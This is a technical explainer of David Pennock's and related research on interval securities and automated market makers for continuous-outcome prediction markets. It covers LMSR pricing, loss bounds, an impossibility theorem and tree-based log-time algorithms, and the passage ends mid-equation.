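# David Pennock on prediction markets for continuous outcomes and interval securities

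## Why betting on a number is hard for a prediction market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoffs depend on a future event, and the prices serve as forecasts of that event. The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and $0 if it doesn't. Feil and Nendel (2026) explain in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* that if a contract on candidate A winning an election trades at 30 cents, the price is usually read as a 30% chance that she wins. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Chen and Pennock (2010) point out in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that an operator who runs a market to get information may be happy to lose some money on it.

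People often want to forecast numbers, such as next year's inflation, a company's sales, or the value of a share index. A market could offer one contract that pays in proportion to the number, and its price would estimate the average, but an average can mislead. Othman and Sandholm (2013), in *The Gates Hillman prediction market*, imagine a market on US inflation over five years in which some traders expect a very low figure and others a very high one. The price settles in the middle, at a rate that hardly anyone expects, and a policy designed around it would be a mistake. The whole probability distribution would be more useful to a policymaker because it shows both the low and the high peaks.

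An interval security pays $1 if the outcome falls in a stated interval and $0 otherwise, so its price is an estimate of the probability of that interval. If traders can buy any interval, the prices together give an estimate of the full probability distribution.

David Pennock is a computer scientist who has designed markets for much of his career. He worked at Yahoo! Research, then helped to lead Microsoft Research in New York, and is now a professor at Rutgers University and director of the research centre DIMACS. The Rutgers RAD Collaboratory credits him with initiating the study of combinatorial prediction markets, where traders bet on sets of outcomes rather than one outcome at a time. His work on intervals appears in two papers. In *Betting on the Real Line*, Gao, Chen and Pennock (2009) asked what happens to three existing kinds of market when traders may choose their own intervals.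 In *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, Pennock and three other co-authors (Dudík, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposed two new market designs, using the example of a bet that the S&P 500 share index will open between 2957.60 and 3804.59 on a particular day.

### Coarse cells and thin markets

The simplest way to run a market on a number is to divide its range into fixed cells before trading starts, which designers call discretization, and sell one contract per cell. Chen and Plott (2002), in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, report twelve forecasts that they made this way inside Hewlett-Packard between 1996 and 1999, eleven of them about product sales. Each forecast had eight to ten cells, each with its own market, and between seven and 26 people traded. The markets opened for a week, at lunchtime and in the evening, because management didn't want trading to take up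 working time. Hewlett-Packard had an official forecast in eight of the twelve cases, and the market's forecast was closer to the actual outcome in six. In three of those six the two forecasts were nearly identical, so the record is a bit less impressive than it sounds, though still decent for markets with so few traders.

Now suppose the ranges run 101–200 and 201–300, and a sales manager is confident that the figure will land between 180 and 220. No contract matches what she knows. She can buy both ranges, but then she has bet on 101 and 300 as heavily as on 200. Gao and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting something better: a preset discretization can keep information out of the prices. The organisers lose detail too. To turn prices into a sales figure, Chen and Plott had to assume that every value inside a range was equally likely. The top range had no upper end at all, so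 they tried leaving it out, and then tried putting all of its probability on its lower edge. (Their results came out much the same either way.)

More cells would fix this if people traded in all of them. But a couple of dozen traders is already few for ten markets. Chen and Plott added about five people from the company's laboratories, partly to increase trading, even though they knew little or nothing about the sales being forecast. With a thousand cells, a seller in any one of them will rarely find a buyer. Economists call this the thin market problem.

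Besides thin trading, separate markets can have inconsistent prices. If traders bid up one range, the others should become cheaper, since only one of them can win. Goel, Pennock and colleagues (2008) observe in *Yoopick* that nothing in a set of separate markets makes this happen. The prices need not even add up to $1, and at Hewlett-Packard they added up to more than $1 in all twelve forecasts. In theory this allows arbitrage, a set of trades that profits whatever the outcome, because a trader could sell one share of every range for more than $1 in total and later pay out exactly $1. Chen and Plott doubted that anyone could have made this profit, because prices moved while a trader placed the many orders required. They had no explanation for why the sum was always above $1.

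Separate cells are also tedious to use. Chen and Pennock give the example of a market on a US presidential election with 539 cells, one for each number of electoral votes the Democrat might win. A trader who expects between 269 and 312 votes has to make 44 purchases to bet on that range.

Financial markets face a version of the same problem with far more money at stake. A call option pays the amount by which a share or index ends above a stated strike price. A trader can approximate an interval security by combining four call options in a condor spread, but the payoff rises gradually at one end of the interval and falls gradually at the other. When Dudík and colleagues looked at S&P 500 options expiring on December 17, 2021, they counted 56 strike prices, enough for around 1,500 distinct intervals, none narrower than 25 index points. These options offer far more choice than Hewlett-Packard's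 ten ranges, but each strike still trades separately. A call option with a strike of 20 must be worth more than the same option with a strike of 30, and the exchange leaves it to traders to enforce this.

### One market for all the intervals

The alternative is for one program to price every interval from a shared distribution. Goel and Pennock, with Daniel Reeves and Cong Yu, built Yoopick at Yahoo! as a Facebook application for sports betting. A user picked a range of point differences and bet that the final margin would land in it. A bet on the range from zero up was an ordinary bet on a team to win, and a bet on the range from the median up was the usual even-odds bet on the spread. A bet on one range changed the odds on ranges that didn't overlap it, which cannot happen with separate markets.

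The Gates Hillman prediction market at Carnegie Mellon University used the same idea to forecast when the university's new computer science buildings would open. It had 365 cells, one per day, and traders chose a start date and an end date. According to Othman and Sandholm, no earlier prediction market had even a tenth as many outcomes. *Automated Market Making* (2012), Othman's doctoral thesis, says the market predicted the opening date successfully but exposed practical flaws in the pricing program. Both systems felt continuous to the user, but Gao and Chen (2010) note in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Continuous-Outcome Market Makers* that they still used a fixed discretization.

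Kalshi and Polymarket, the big platforms of 2026, mainly run limit order books. Participants post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and a trade happens when a new order matches a standing one. Together the two platforms passed $150 billion in lifetime trading volume in April, according to *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026). Polymarket started with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone, but later dropped it, as Aldridge (2026) recounts in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*.

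These platforms still divide a number's possible values among separate contracts. Kalshi's contracts on economic statistics typically pay if the figure lands above some threshold or inside some bracket, and researchers who want a distribution have to reassemble it. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) describes how to subtract neighbouring threshold prices to get the probability of the range between them, set any negative results to zero, and rescale the rest to sum to one. Negative results can appear because each contract is priced separately. If "inflation above 0.3%" trades at 42 cents while "inflation above 0.2%" trades at 40, the range between them has an implied probability of minus 2%. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) lists liquidity fragmentation, the splitting of traders and capital across many similar contracts, among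 the limitations of today's markets. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) nonetheless judge the repaired distributions a valuable benchmark for researchers and policymakers.

An order book works without a subsidy when there are plenty of traders. Aldridge argues that an automated market maker is worth its cost when counterparties are scarce, and the no-trade theorem supports this. Trade between two people is zero-sum, so a rational trader whose only motive is profit should suspect that anyone willing to take the other side knows something she doesn't, and should stay out. A market maker willing to lose a limited amount removes this suspicion, because the informed traders' gains now come out of the subsidy. A market on a presidential election doesn't need a subsidy, but one on a monthly sales figure that two dozen people know anything about probably does.

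### How the logarithmic market scoring rule sets prices

An automated market maker usually sets its prices with a cost function, a formula C that takes the number of shares sold so far in each cell and returns the total money traders have paid in, plus a fixed starting value. If a purchase changes the share counts from q to q′, the buyer pays C(q′) − C(q). The current price of a cell is the slope of C with respect to that cell's share count, meaning the cost per share of a tiny purchase.

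The economist Robin Hanson proposed the most widely used version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. With N cells, and natural logarithms throughout,

C(q) = b log( exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(q_N/b) )

and the price of cell i is

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / ( exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(q_N/b) ).

Each price is a cell's share of a common total, so the prices always sum to $1 and leave no arbitrage. Buying shares in one cell raises the total, which automatically lowers the price of every other cell. The price of an interval is the sum of its cells' prices. The liquidity parameter, b, sets how slowly prices move as people buy. Chen and Pennock call choosing it "more art than science". If b is too small, buying a few shares moves the price sharply, and if it is too large, even heavy trading barely moves it.

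The price of a large order follows from the same formula. Buying s shares of an interval multiplies each of the interval's terms in the sum by exp(s/b) and leaves the other terms alone. If the interval's current price is p, the order therefore costs

b log( 1 − p + p exp(s/b) ).

This also shows how much the operator can lose. Suppose a trader knows the answer and keeps buying the winning cell. Her profit is s minus the cost, and as s grows it approaches b log(1/p), where p is the price at which she started. The operator would lose the same amount if many traders split the purchases, because Goel and colleagues show that its loss depends only on the winning cell's opening and closing prices. If all N cells open at the same price, 1/N, the worst-case loss is b log N. With b = 100, that is about $230 for ten cells like Hewlett-Packard's and about $590 for 365 days.

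### What goes wrong as the cells shrink

Suppose b is still 100 and a trader orders 1,000 shares, which pay $1,000 if they win. The factor exp(s/b) is then exp(10), or about 22,026. If the interval's price starts at 0.001, the order costs 100 × log(0.999 + 22.026), or about $314, because her own buying raises the price from a tenth of a cent to about 96 cents. If the price starts at 0.000001, the order costs 100 × log(1.022), or about $2.18, for the same possible $1,000 payout.

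A trader who is only guessing would be paying far too much at $2.18, since a one-in-a-million chance of $1,000 is worth a tenth of a cent. But a trader who knows the answer to that precision would make a profit of almost $1,000. She also has no reason to stop at 1,000 shares, because her order has only raised the price to about two cents. Buying another 1,000 would bring her total cost to about $619 and her profit to about $1,381, which is almost exactly the worst-case loss for a market that opened with a million equal cells.

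Each time the operator cuts every cell in half, the worst-case loss rises by only b log 2, about $69 here. Dudík and colleagues set up a grid for the S&P 500 with one cell for each cent, up to a cap of $5,242.87. That makes 524,288 cells, and the worst-case loss is still only about $1,317, which an operator might well pay. But the loss grows without limit as the cells shrink, and the 2009 paper proved that it is infinite for an LMSR over a truly continuous range.

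Lowering b would shrink the loss but make prices more sensitive to each order. The operator would need a b of about 17.5 to run the one-cent grid on the ten-cell market's $230 budget. An order for 100 shares on an even-odds interval would then raise its price from 50 cents to above 99, compared with 73 cents when b = 100.

As the cells get smaller, computing time grows much faster than the worst-case loss. The sum in the denominator of the price formula has one term per cell, and standard implementations go through the cells one by one, so halving every cell doubles the work. A computer can add half a million terms quickly, but traders who may choose endpoints of any precision can ask for finer cells. Halving every cell in the one-cent grid ten times produces more than 500 million cells but adds only $693 to the worst-case loss. In 2021, Pennock and his co-authors addressed this problem with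 algorithms whose running time grows with the logarithm of the number of intervals.

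## Betting on the Real Line: three mechanisms and a limit on all of them

The three markets that Gao and colleagues extended to freely chosen intervals differ in how much the operator can lose. The operator of a call market risks nothing, the operator of a dynamic parimutuel market risks a fixed sum, and the operator of an LMSR can lose an unlimited amount.

### Matching orders in a call market

A call market collects orders for a while and then decides all at once which to accept. Each order specifies an interval security, a number of shares and a price per share. The organiser accepts a set of orders only if the money coming in covers the payout whatever the outcome.

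A continuous range has infinitely many outcomes, but only the endpoints of the orders matter. Between two neighbouring endpoints, the same orders win wherever the outcome lands. Gao and colleagues show that n orders cut the line into at most 2n + 1 pieces, which they call states, so the organiser has at most 2n + 1 cases to check. Suppose order i offers v_i per share for q_i shares, and the organiser accepts a fraction x_i of it, between 0 and 1. Let I_i(s) be 1 if order i wins in state s and 0 if it loses. The organiser then chooses the fractions to make c as large as possible, subject to

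Σ (v_i − I_i(s)) q_i x_i ≥ c for every state s.

The left side is the organiser's profit in state s, so c is the worst-case profit. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the number of orders. If the largest possible c is zero or less, the organiser rejects every order.

Ann and Ben are betting on a sales figure between 0 and 400. Ann offers 60 cents a share for 100 shares of 0–200, and Ben offers 55 cents a share for 100 shares of 200–400. Together they pay $115, and at most one of them can win $100, so the organiser accepts both orders and keeps at least $15. If Ben instead wants 180–400 at the same price, both win when sales land between 180 and 200, and the organiser owes $200 after collecting $115. Accepting part of each order doesn't help, because the organiser would still lose 40 cents on each of Ann's shares and 45 cents on each of Ben's, so it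 has to reject both orders, however unlikely the overlap is.

The linear program can also match more than two traders at once. If three traders each offer 40 cents, for the intervals 0–100, 100–200 and 200–400, any two offers are too little to cover a $1 payout, but all three add up to $1.20.

Gao and colleagues raised two objections to their own mechanism. Traders who choose their own intervals spread across so many that matches become rare, which worsens the thin market problem. And because the organiser adds no money, the no-trade theorem applies in full. The accepted pair shows why, since Ann and Ben together pay $115 for contracts that return at most $100, so as a pair they are certain to lose money.

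### How a correct bet loses money in a dynamic parimutuel market

At a racetrack, the winners divide the pot in proportion to their stakes. If bettors put $800 on horse A and $200 on horse B, and A wins, every dollar on A returns $1.25. A dollar staked early earns the same as a dollar staked at the last minute, so everyone has a reason to wait for more news. In *A Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Market for Hedging, Wagering, and Information Aggregation*, Pennock (2004) proposed the dynamic parimutuel market (DPM), which sells shares in the pot at prices that rise with demand. Each winning share receives an equal part of the pot, but someone who backs an unpopular outcome early gets more shares for her money.

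Gao and colleagues started from a version in which the pot holds κ√(q₁² + … + q_N²), where the operator chooses the constant κ. The price of outcome i is κq_i divided by the same square root, and if i wins, each share in it pays the pot divided by q_i. The square root is never smaller than q_i, so a share never costs more than κ and a winning share never pays less than κ. Anyone who picks the right outcome therefore at least gets her money back. This guarantee still holds when the outcomes are all the whole numbers, as with unit sales of a printer. The operator starts with shares in a few outcomes and adds others on request.

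For a continuous range, let q(x) be the number of shares that cover the point x. The pot and the payoff per winning share at outcome x* become

C = κ √( ∫ q(y)² dy ) and o(x*) = C / q(x*).

A trader who buys δ shares of an interval raises q by δ everywhere inside it and pays the increase in C. The operator has to put in some shares at the start because prices are undefined when q is zero everywhere. After that, the market only redistributes money, so the operator can lose at most the cost of those opening shares.

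The guarantee for correct bettors disappears, though. Set κ = 1 and let the operator start with one share everywhere on the range from 0 to 1, which puts $1 in the pot. Ann buys one share of the whole range. That doubles q, so the pot rises to $2 and she pays $1. Her bet cannot be wrong. Ben then buys 98 shares of an interval only 0.0001 wide that contains the outcome. Inside it q is now 100, and the pot is

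√(4 × 0.9999 + 10,000 × 0.0001) ≈ $2.236.

Each winning share pays $2.236 / 100, or about 2.2 cents. Ann paid $1 and gets back 2.2 cents. Ben paid about 24 cents and gets back $2.19.

Ben adds many claims on the pot but very little money, because on a continuous range the integral multiplies the square of his shares by the width of his interval. With a fixed list of outcomes, his purchase would have added a lot of money.

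Gao and colleagues considered a minimum interval width, z, and proved that a winning share then pays at least κ√(z/2), while a share in an interval of width w can cost as much as κ√w. Since w is never smaller than z, the highest possible price is always above the lowest possible payoff. If z is 0.01 and Ben buys his 98 shares at that width, he pays about $8.20 and the pot reaches $10.20. Ann gets back 10 cents instead of 2.2 cents, but she still loses 90 cents on a bet that couldn't be wrong. Any trader with a correct but broad forecast runs the same risk, and the size of her loss depends on what other people do after she has paid.

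### Unlimited loss in the continuous LMSR

The continuous LMSR keeps the fixed $1 payoff, so later trades can't hurt a correct bettor. Its cost function replaces the sum over cells with an integral:

C = b log ∫ exp(q(y)/b) dy.

On a range from 0 to 1 where nobody has traded yet, the price of an interval is its width w, and s shares of it cost b log(1 − w + w exp(s/b)). A trader who knows the outcome can pick any s and buy s shares of an interval around the outcome with w = exp(−s/b). This costs her b log(2 − w), which is less than b log 2. With b = 100, she pays under $70 to win s dollars, whether s is a thousand or a billion, so the operator's loss has no limit.

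The width she needs shrinks very fast, however. A payout of $1,000 requires an interval about 0.000045 wide, and a payout of $10,000 requires one about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ wide. Published inflation figures are far less precise than that, so in practice the operator's loss is finite. But an operator who lets traders choose the precision can't set a budget in advance. *Decentralized Prediction Markets and Sports Books* (Amini, Bichuch and Feinstein, 2023) shows that an LMSR with a fixed cash reserve can cover every possible bet only if b shrinks towards zero as the number of outcomes grows.

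A minimum interval width doesn't help here either. Suppose every interval must be at least z wide. The trader can buy s shares of each of two intervals of width z that overlap only in a region of width w around the outcome. Both bets win if the outcome falls in the overlap.

Gao and colleagues used this construction in their appendix and reached the right conclusion, but the last step of the proof is wrong. They wrote that the price density at the outcome approaches 0 as the purchases grow and the sliver shrinks. Their expression actually grows without limit. It is also only an upper bound on the density, so correcting the direction is not enough to prove a large loss. The exact cost settles it. The sliver carries 2s shares, the rest of the two intervals carries s shares, and the remainder of the range carries none, so the trader pays

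b log( 1 − 2z + w + 2(z − w) exp(s/b) + w exp(2s/b) ).

If she again chooses w = exp(−s/b), the quantity in brackets is at most (1 + 2z) exp(s/b). The density at the outcome is then at least exp(s/b) / (1 + 2z), which grows without limit as s increases. Her cost is at most s + b log(1 + 2z), and she receives 2s, so her profit is at least s − b log(1 + 2z). With b = 100, z = 0.1 and s = 1,000, she pays $1,018 and receives $2,000. The minimum width means she has to put up far more money, but it doesn't cap her winnings.

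### The 2010 impossibility theorem

Gao and Chen then asked whether some other formula could do better. They considered every market maker that charges traders the change in a cost function and whose prices always form a probability density over the range. They wanted such a market maker to have four properties:

- Domain consistency: a bet on the whole range pays back exactly what it cost. They prove that this is equivalent to contracts paying $1 or nothing.
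- Responsive prices: buying shares in any part of an interval raises the price of that interval. The price therefore never reaches $1, and an informed trader can always gain by buying more.
- Bounded loss: the operator can name in advance the most it could lose.
- Interval cost continuity: the cost of a given number of shares changes smoothly with the width of the interval, and falls to zero as the width does.

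Gao and Chen proved that no market maker in this class can have all four if traders may bet on intervals of any width. In their proof, a trader knows the outcome and has a fixed budget, say $50. She can choose any payout, however large, and narrow her interval until $50 is enough to buy it.

"Betting on the Real Line" also gives a neater way around a minimum interval width. The trader buys equal numbers of shares in two intervals, one covering every value below a point just above the outcome and the other covering every value above a point just below it, and sells the same number of shares in the whole range. The three trades cancel everywhere except in the narrow interval between the two points. Several people could place the trades in any order, so the pattern would be hard for an operator to detect. The DPM falls outside the theorem because its prices don't form a probability density.

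A short calculation that is not in Gao and Chen's paper shows where the conflict lies. Suppose the operator can never lose more than B. If the first trader buys s shares of an interval for a total price P and wins, the operator loses s − P. That can't exceed B, so

P ≥ s − B.

This inequality doesn't depend on the interval's width. If B is $100, an order for 1,000 shares must cost at least $900, whether it covers half the range or a billionth of it. So when s is larger than B, the cost cannot fall to zero as the interval narrows. The argument doesn't assume responsive prices. Gao and Chen suggested that an operator might bound its loss by giving up responsive prices, for instance by letting a price jump to $1 after enough purchases. That would work, but only because it also breaks interval cost continuity. Any market maker with $1 contracts, free choice of interval and a bounded loss has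 to charge almost full price for large orders.

### Market makers with a bounded loss

Gao and Chen tried cutting the range into cells as orders arrive. When an order's endpoint falls inside a cell, the market splits that cell and then handles the trade with an ordinary LMSR. If the pieces share the old cell's price equally, whatever their widths, an order can cut the winning cell's price to no less than a third of its previous value. The market maker's loss after M orders is then at most bM log 3. With b = 100, this bound is finite but grows by about $110 with each order.

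The incentives are also bad. Pieces of very different widths have the same price, so a trader does best by buying the widest one, whatever she believes. She can even create this bargain herself by ordering a tiny interval near one end of an uncut range, which splits the range into three pieces at 33 cents each, one of them nearly as wide as the whole range. Splitting the price in proportion to width would remove the bargain but bring back the unlimited loss.

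Another approach is for the operator to stop selling at some point. *Distribution Markets* (White 2024), written for the investment firm Paradigm, proposes a market in which traders move an entire probability curve instead of buying intervals. Its formula resembles the continuous DPM's. The market holds √(∫ f(x)² dx) constant, where f(x) is what the operator owes traders at outcome x. Payouts are fixed at the time of the trade, so the operator could owe more at the peak of a very narrow curve than it has deposited. White proposes either capping the payout at the deposit or refusing bell curves below a minimum standard deviation. The operator has to double the deposit to accept a curve a quarter as wide.

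Othman and Sandholm (2012), in *Automated Market Makers That Enable New Settings*, put no such limit on what traders can buy. They extended a method that Chen and Pennock had introduced in 2007, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, where the operator prices every trade so that its average utility over the outcomes stays the same. Utility here means a formula for how much the operator values each amount of money. With logarithmic utility and an opening reserve of x₀, the cost function C is the solution of

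∫ log( C − q(x) ) μ(x) dx = log x₀,

where μ is a probability density that the operator chooses at the start and that is positive everywhere. C counts the reserve plus everything traders have paid, so C − q(x) is the money the operator would have left at outcome x. The logarithm falls without limit as that amount approaches zero. No finite gain elsewhere can compensate for running out of money on an interval, so the price always rises enough to prevent it, and the operator can lose no more than x₀. The LMSR corresponds to an exponential utility function, which stays finite even when the operator is in debt. A huge debt on a narrow enough interval then barely changes the average.

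Suppose x₀ is $100, μ is uniform, and a trader orders 1,000 shares. The equation gives a cost of $909.90 for half of the range and $900.00, to the nearest cent, for a tenth of it. The second cost is almost exactly the minimum of s − B. The weakness is that a trader who knows only which half is correct makes $90 from this order, leaving less than $10 of the operator's money to reward anyone with finer information. In an LMSR with b = 100, knowing the correct half is worth at most $69 at the start, while knowing the correct tenth is worth up to $230.

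*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Pennock co-wrote, studies the version with N equally weighted outcomes, the constant log utility market maker (CLUM). Its worst-case loss equals the opening reserve for any N, so an operator can add outcomes during trading. Dudík and colleagues (2021) saw computing time as the drawback and achieved a constant loss with a series of linked LMSRs instead.

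Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2013), in *Cost Function Market Makers for Measurable Spaces*, state that Othman and Sandholm's market maker still has unbounded loss on continuous ranges. This is true if traders can bet on a single exact value, because a single point adds nothing to an integral and the market maker would charge nothing for the bet. Contracts that include both endpoints unintentionally allow such bets, since bets on 0–0.5 and on 0.5–1 both win at exactly 0.5. If every interval includes its left endpoint and excludes its right one, as in Dudík and colleagues' designs, traders can't bet on a single value and the loss limit of x₀ holds.

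Chen and colleagues' own market maker can handle bets on single values. They blame the earlier failures on an assumption that the market's beliefs always have a density, meaning that no single value ever has a positive probability. Their market can put a lump of probability on one value, so heavy buying there raises its price. The cost function is the largest value, over all beliefs p, of the expected payout under p minus a penalty R(p), where

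R(p) = (sum of the squared lumps) − ∫ arctan( density of p ) dx.

The squared lumps penalize beliefs that concentrate probability on single values, and the arctan term favors beliefs that spread it out. The penalty limits the operator's loss. Before any trading, the best belief is the uniform one, and C equals arctan 1, or π/4. After any set of trades, one possible belief puts all its probability on the value with the highest payout. Its penalty is 1, so C is at least that payout minus 1. The operator's loss is the payout minus the rise in C, so it can't exceed 1 + π/4, or about $1.79. An operator with a different budget can multiply the whole formula by a constant.

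This formula can be scaled to a worst-case loss of $100, but it does not keep prices responsive. The price of a security on half the range reaches $1 after about 45 shares are bought. By then, a trader who knows the outcome is in that half has made about $13. A trader who knows the correct tenth of the range can make about $36, and one who knows a very narrow interval can make up to $44. Only a bet on the exact value can win the full $100.

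## The first 2021 design: LMSR prices from a balanced tree

In their first design, Dudík and colleagues kept the LMSR price formula and changed only the method for computing its sum over the cells. Their market charges exactly what an ordinary LMSR charges, but the time per trade grows with the logarithm of the number of distinct endpoints traders have used.

The weight of a cell is exp(q/b), where q is the number of shares traders hold in it. The price of an interval is the total weight of its cells divided by the total weight of the whole range. Buying s shares of an interval multiplies the weight of each of its cells by exp(s/b), so their total weight grows by the same factor. The method depends on this fact, because a program that has stored the total can update it with one multiplication, however many cells the interval contains.

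### What the tree stores

Outcomes lie on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator can map any range onto this scale with an increasing function, even a range with no upper limit. An interval's opening price equals its width on this scale, so the choice of function also sets the opening forecast. Each interval [α, β) includes α and excludes β.

The program keeps its totals in a binary tree. The node at the top, called the root, covers the whole range. A node either has two children, which divide its interval between them, or has none, in which case it is a leaf. Each node stores four things:

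- its interval, [α, β)
- its height, meaning the number of steps down to the deepest leaf below it
- a share count s, which applies to every outcome in the interval
- a partial sum S, which is the interval's total weight if one ignores any shares at higher nodes

For a leaf,

S = exp(s/b) × (β − α),

and for any other node,

S = exp(s/b) × (S_left + S_right).

Width can be used in place of the number of cells because every outcome in a leaf has the same number of shares. That number is the sum of s over all nodes on the path from the root to the leaf. No node lies above the root, so the root's S is the total weight of the range, up to a constant that cancels out of every price.

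### Pricing and buying along one path

The program only has to handle intervals that run to the top of the range. The price of [α, β) is the price of [α, 1) minus the price of [β, 1). Buying s shares of [α, β) is the same as buying s shares of [α, 1) and selling s shares of [β, 1), because the two trades cancel from β upwards. The total cost is also the same, because an LMSR charges only for the change in C.

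To price [α, 1), the program starts at the root and moves down the tree towards α, keeping a running product P of the factors exp(s/b) at the nodes it passes through. Whenever it turns left, the right child lies entirely inside [α, 1), so the program adds P × S_right / S_root to the price without visiting that child's descendants. If it reaches a node that begins exactly at α, it adds that node's whole share of the total weight. If it reaches a leaf with α in its interior, it adds only the part of the leaf's share to the right of α, in proportion to width. An order at price p then costs b log(1 − p + p exp(s/b)), by the usual LMSR formula.

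A purchase of s shares follows the same path as a price query. At each right child that the query would count, the program adds s to the share count and multiplies S by exp(s/b). If α falls inside a leaf, the program splits the leaf at α and adds the shares to the right-hand part. It then climbs back to the root, recalculating S at each node from its two children.

Suppose b = 1 and nobody has traded, so the tree is a single leaf with S = 1. Ann buys log 4 shares (about 1.39) of [0.5, 1). The program splits the leaf at 0.5 into two leaves with S = 0.5 each, then multiplies the upper leaf's S by 4. The root's sum is now 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the price of [0.5, 1) is 2 / 2.5, or 80 cents. Ann pays log 2.5, about 92 cents.

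Ben then buys log 2 shares of [0.25, 1). The price of that interval is 90 cents, which is 80 cents for [0.5, 1) plus half of the remaining 20 cents for [0.25, 0.5). His order costs log(0.1 + 0.9 × 2) = log 1.9, or about 64 cents. The program turns left at the root and doubles S for [0.5, 1) from 2 to 4. It then splits [0, 0.5) at 0.25 and doubles S for the new leaf [0.25, 0.5) from 0.25 to 0.5. On the way back up, it sets the sum for [0, 0.5) to 0.75 and the root's sum to 4.75.

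| Leaf | Shares | S | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.25) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.053 |
| [0.25, 0.5) | log 2 | 0.5 | 0.105 |
| [0.5, 1) | log 8 | 4 | 0.842 |

The root's sum has grown from 2.5 to 4.75, a factor of 1.9, and Ben's cost is the logarithm of that factor.

### Keeping the paths short

If each new order landed a little closer to zero than the last, every split would lengthen the same path, and the tree would turn into a long chain. Dudík and colleagues prevent this with the rules of an AVL tree, a self-balancing structure from 1962. The heights of a node's two children may differ by at most one. When a split breaks this rule, the program regroups neighbouring parts of the tree in an operation called a rotation.

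A rotation has to leave every outcome's share count alone, and shares at the nodes make this slightly awkward. Take the market after Ann's order, and suppose that [0.5, 1) has since acquired two children, [0.5, 0.75) and [0.75, 1), each with S = 0.25. Ann's log 4 shares are still at the parent. The program wants to remove that parent and group [0, 0.5) with [0.5, 0.75) instead. It first moves Ann's shares down to both children, which multiplies each child's S by 4. The parent then holds no shares, so deleting it changes nothing, and the new group starts with no shares of its own. The total is the same before and after:

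0.5 + 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = (0.5 + 1) + 1 = 2.5.

One split requires at most two rotations, and each rotation changes only a few nodes. A thousand trades can introduce at most 2,000 endpoints, and the balance rule then keeps every path to at most 15 steps. Even if traders used every endpoint on the one-cent S&P 500 grid of 524,288 cells, the limit would be 27 steps. Hossain, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities*, proved that no algorithm for an LMSR on intervals can beat logarithmic time in the worst case, so there is little room for a faster algorithm.

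The tree does not reduce the operator's worst-case loss, which is still bK log 2 on a grid with K bits of precision because the prices are LMSR prices. The program works without a preset K and accepts endpoints with any number of digits, so an operator who wants to cap the loss has to limit precision separately.

### A market maker with constant loss but no common factor

The constant log utility market maker (CLUM) has the opposite combination of strengths: a constant worst-case loss, but prices that are harder to compute. Papireddygari and colleagues define its cost function C(q), for an opening reserve of C₀, as the solution of

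(1/N) × Σ log( C(q) − q_j ) = log C₀,

where the sum runs over all N cells and C(q) − q_j is the money left if cell j wins. Equivalently, the product of these amounts never changes, which is also how the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap prices swaps between two coins.

A cell's price is proportional to 1/(C − q_j), so this fraction takes the place of the LMSR's weight. Suppose C is $200 and an order covers two cells, one with no shares and the other with 100. Before the order, the operator would have $200 left if the empty cell won and $100 if the other did. If the order costs $40 less than it could pay out, these amounts fall to $160 and $60, so the empty cell's weight rises by 25% and the other's by 67%. Weights outside the interval also change by different factors, because C has risen. Since the factors differ, a stored total of weights can't be updated with a single multiplication.

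Prices become extremely hard to compute when traders bet on combinations of yes-or-no events. Papireddygari and colleagues consider contracts that each pay if at least one of two conditions holds, such as "A happens or B doesn't". If traders buy the same huge number of shares in every contract on a list, the outcomes that satisfy the whole list share nearly all of the probability equally. If there are 40 such outcomes, each has a price just under 1/40. Anyone who could compute that price quickly could also quickly count the outcomes that satisfy the list, and computer scientists know of no fast way to do this in general.

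The paper therefore proposes approximating C by repeated guesses. C must lie between the largest holding in any cell and that holding plus C₀, so a program can guess a value, check whether the average logarithm is too high or too low, and halve the range. The program calculates the logarithms exactly for the cells with the largest holding, since these can be very negative when C is close to that holding, and estimates the rest from a random sample of cells. If traders can only buy whole shares, every other cell has at least one share fewer, which keeps its logarithm at zero or above and makes sampling reliable. With a probability that the operator chooses, the estimate of C is right to within a factor of 1 + 2ε. The required sample size doesn't depend directly on N.

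For interval securities, a balanced tree tracks the largest share count and the number of cells that have it. Each node represents an endpoint and stores the share count of the piece that begins there, along with the largest count in its subtree and the number of cells with that count. Adding s shares to every cell in a subtree raises the largest count by s and doesn't change how many cells have it, so the program can record the addition once at the top of the subtree and pass it down later. An update takes logarithmic time, and the root always stores both values for the whole tree.

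The guarantee applies to C, but a trader pays the difference between two values of C. If C is $10,000 and ε is 0.005, each estimate of C can be off by about $100, while one share never costs more than $1. By the paper's formula, guaranteeing C to within a cent would take around 10¹⁶ samples, far more work than summing all 524,288 cells of the S&P 500 grid.

### Does an exact price require reading every cell?

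Papireddygari and colleagues argue for sampling partly by claiming that any exact method must take time proportional to N. Their proof, in the October 2025 version of the paper, considers an algorithm that leaves one cell unread. Such an algorithm would quote the same price in two markets that differ only in that cell, and they state that the true prices differ. But the order they use is for one share of the whole range, which costs exactly $1 in both markets because raising every q_j by 1 raises C by exactly 1.

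Using a smaller interval repairs the proof, though neither this repair nor the objection after it comes from the paper. In an empty market, one share of the lower half should cost about 50 cents. If the unread cell instead holds a million shares, nearly all of the probability is in that cell, so the correct cost is close to $1 if the cell is in the lower half and close to zero if it is in the upper half. An algorithm that skips the cell can't determine which price to quote.

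Even so, the bound covers only programs that have to look up cells one at a time, and a market maker has its own records of what it sold. All the cells between two neighbouring endpoints hold the same number of shares. If piece i contains n_i cells with q_i shares each, the defining equation becomes

Σ n_i log( C − q_i ) = N log C₀,

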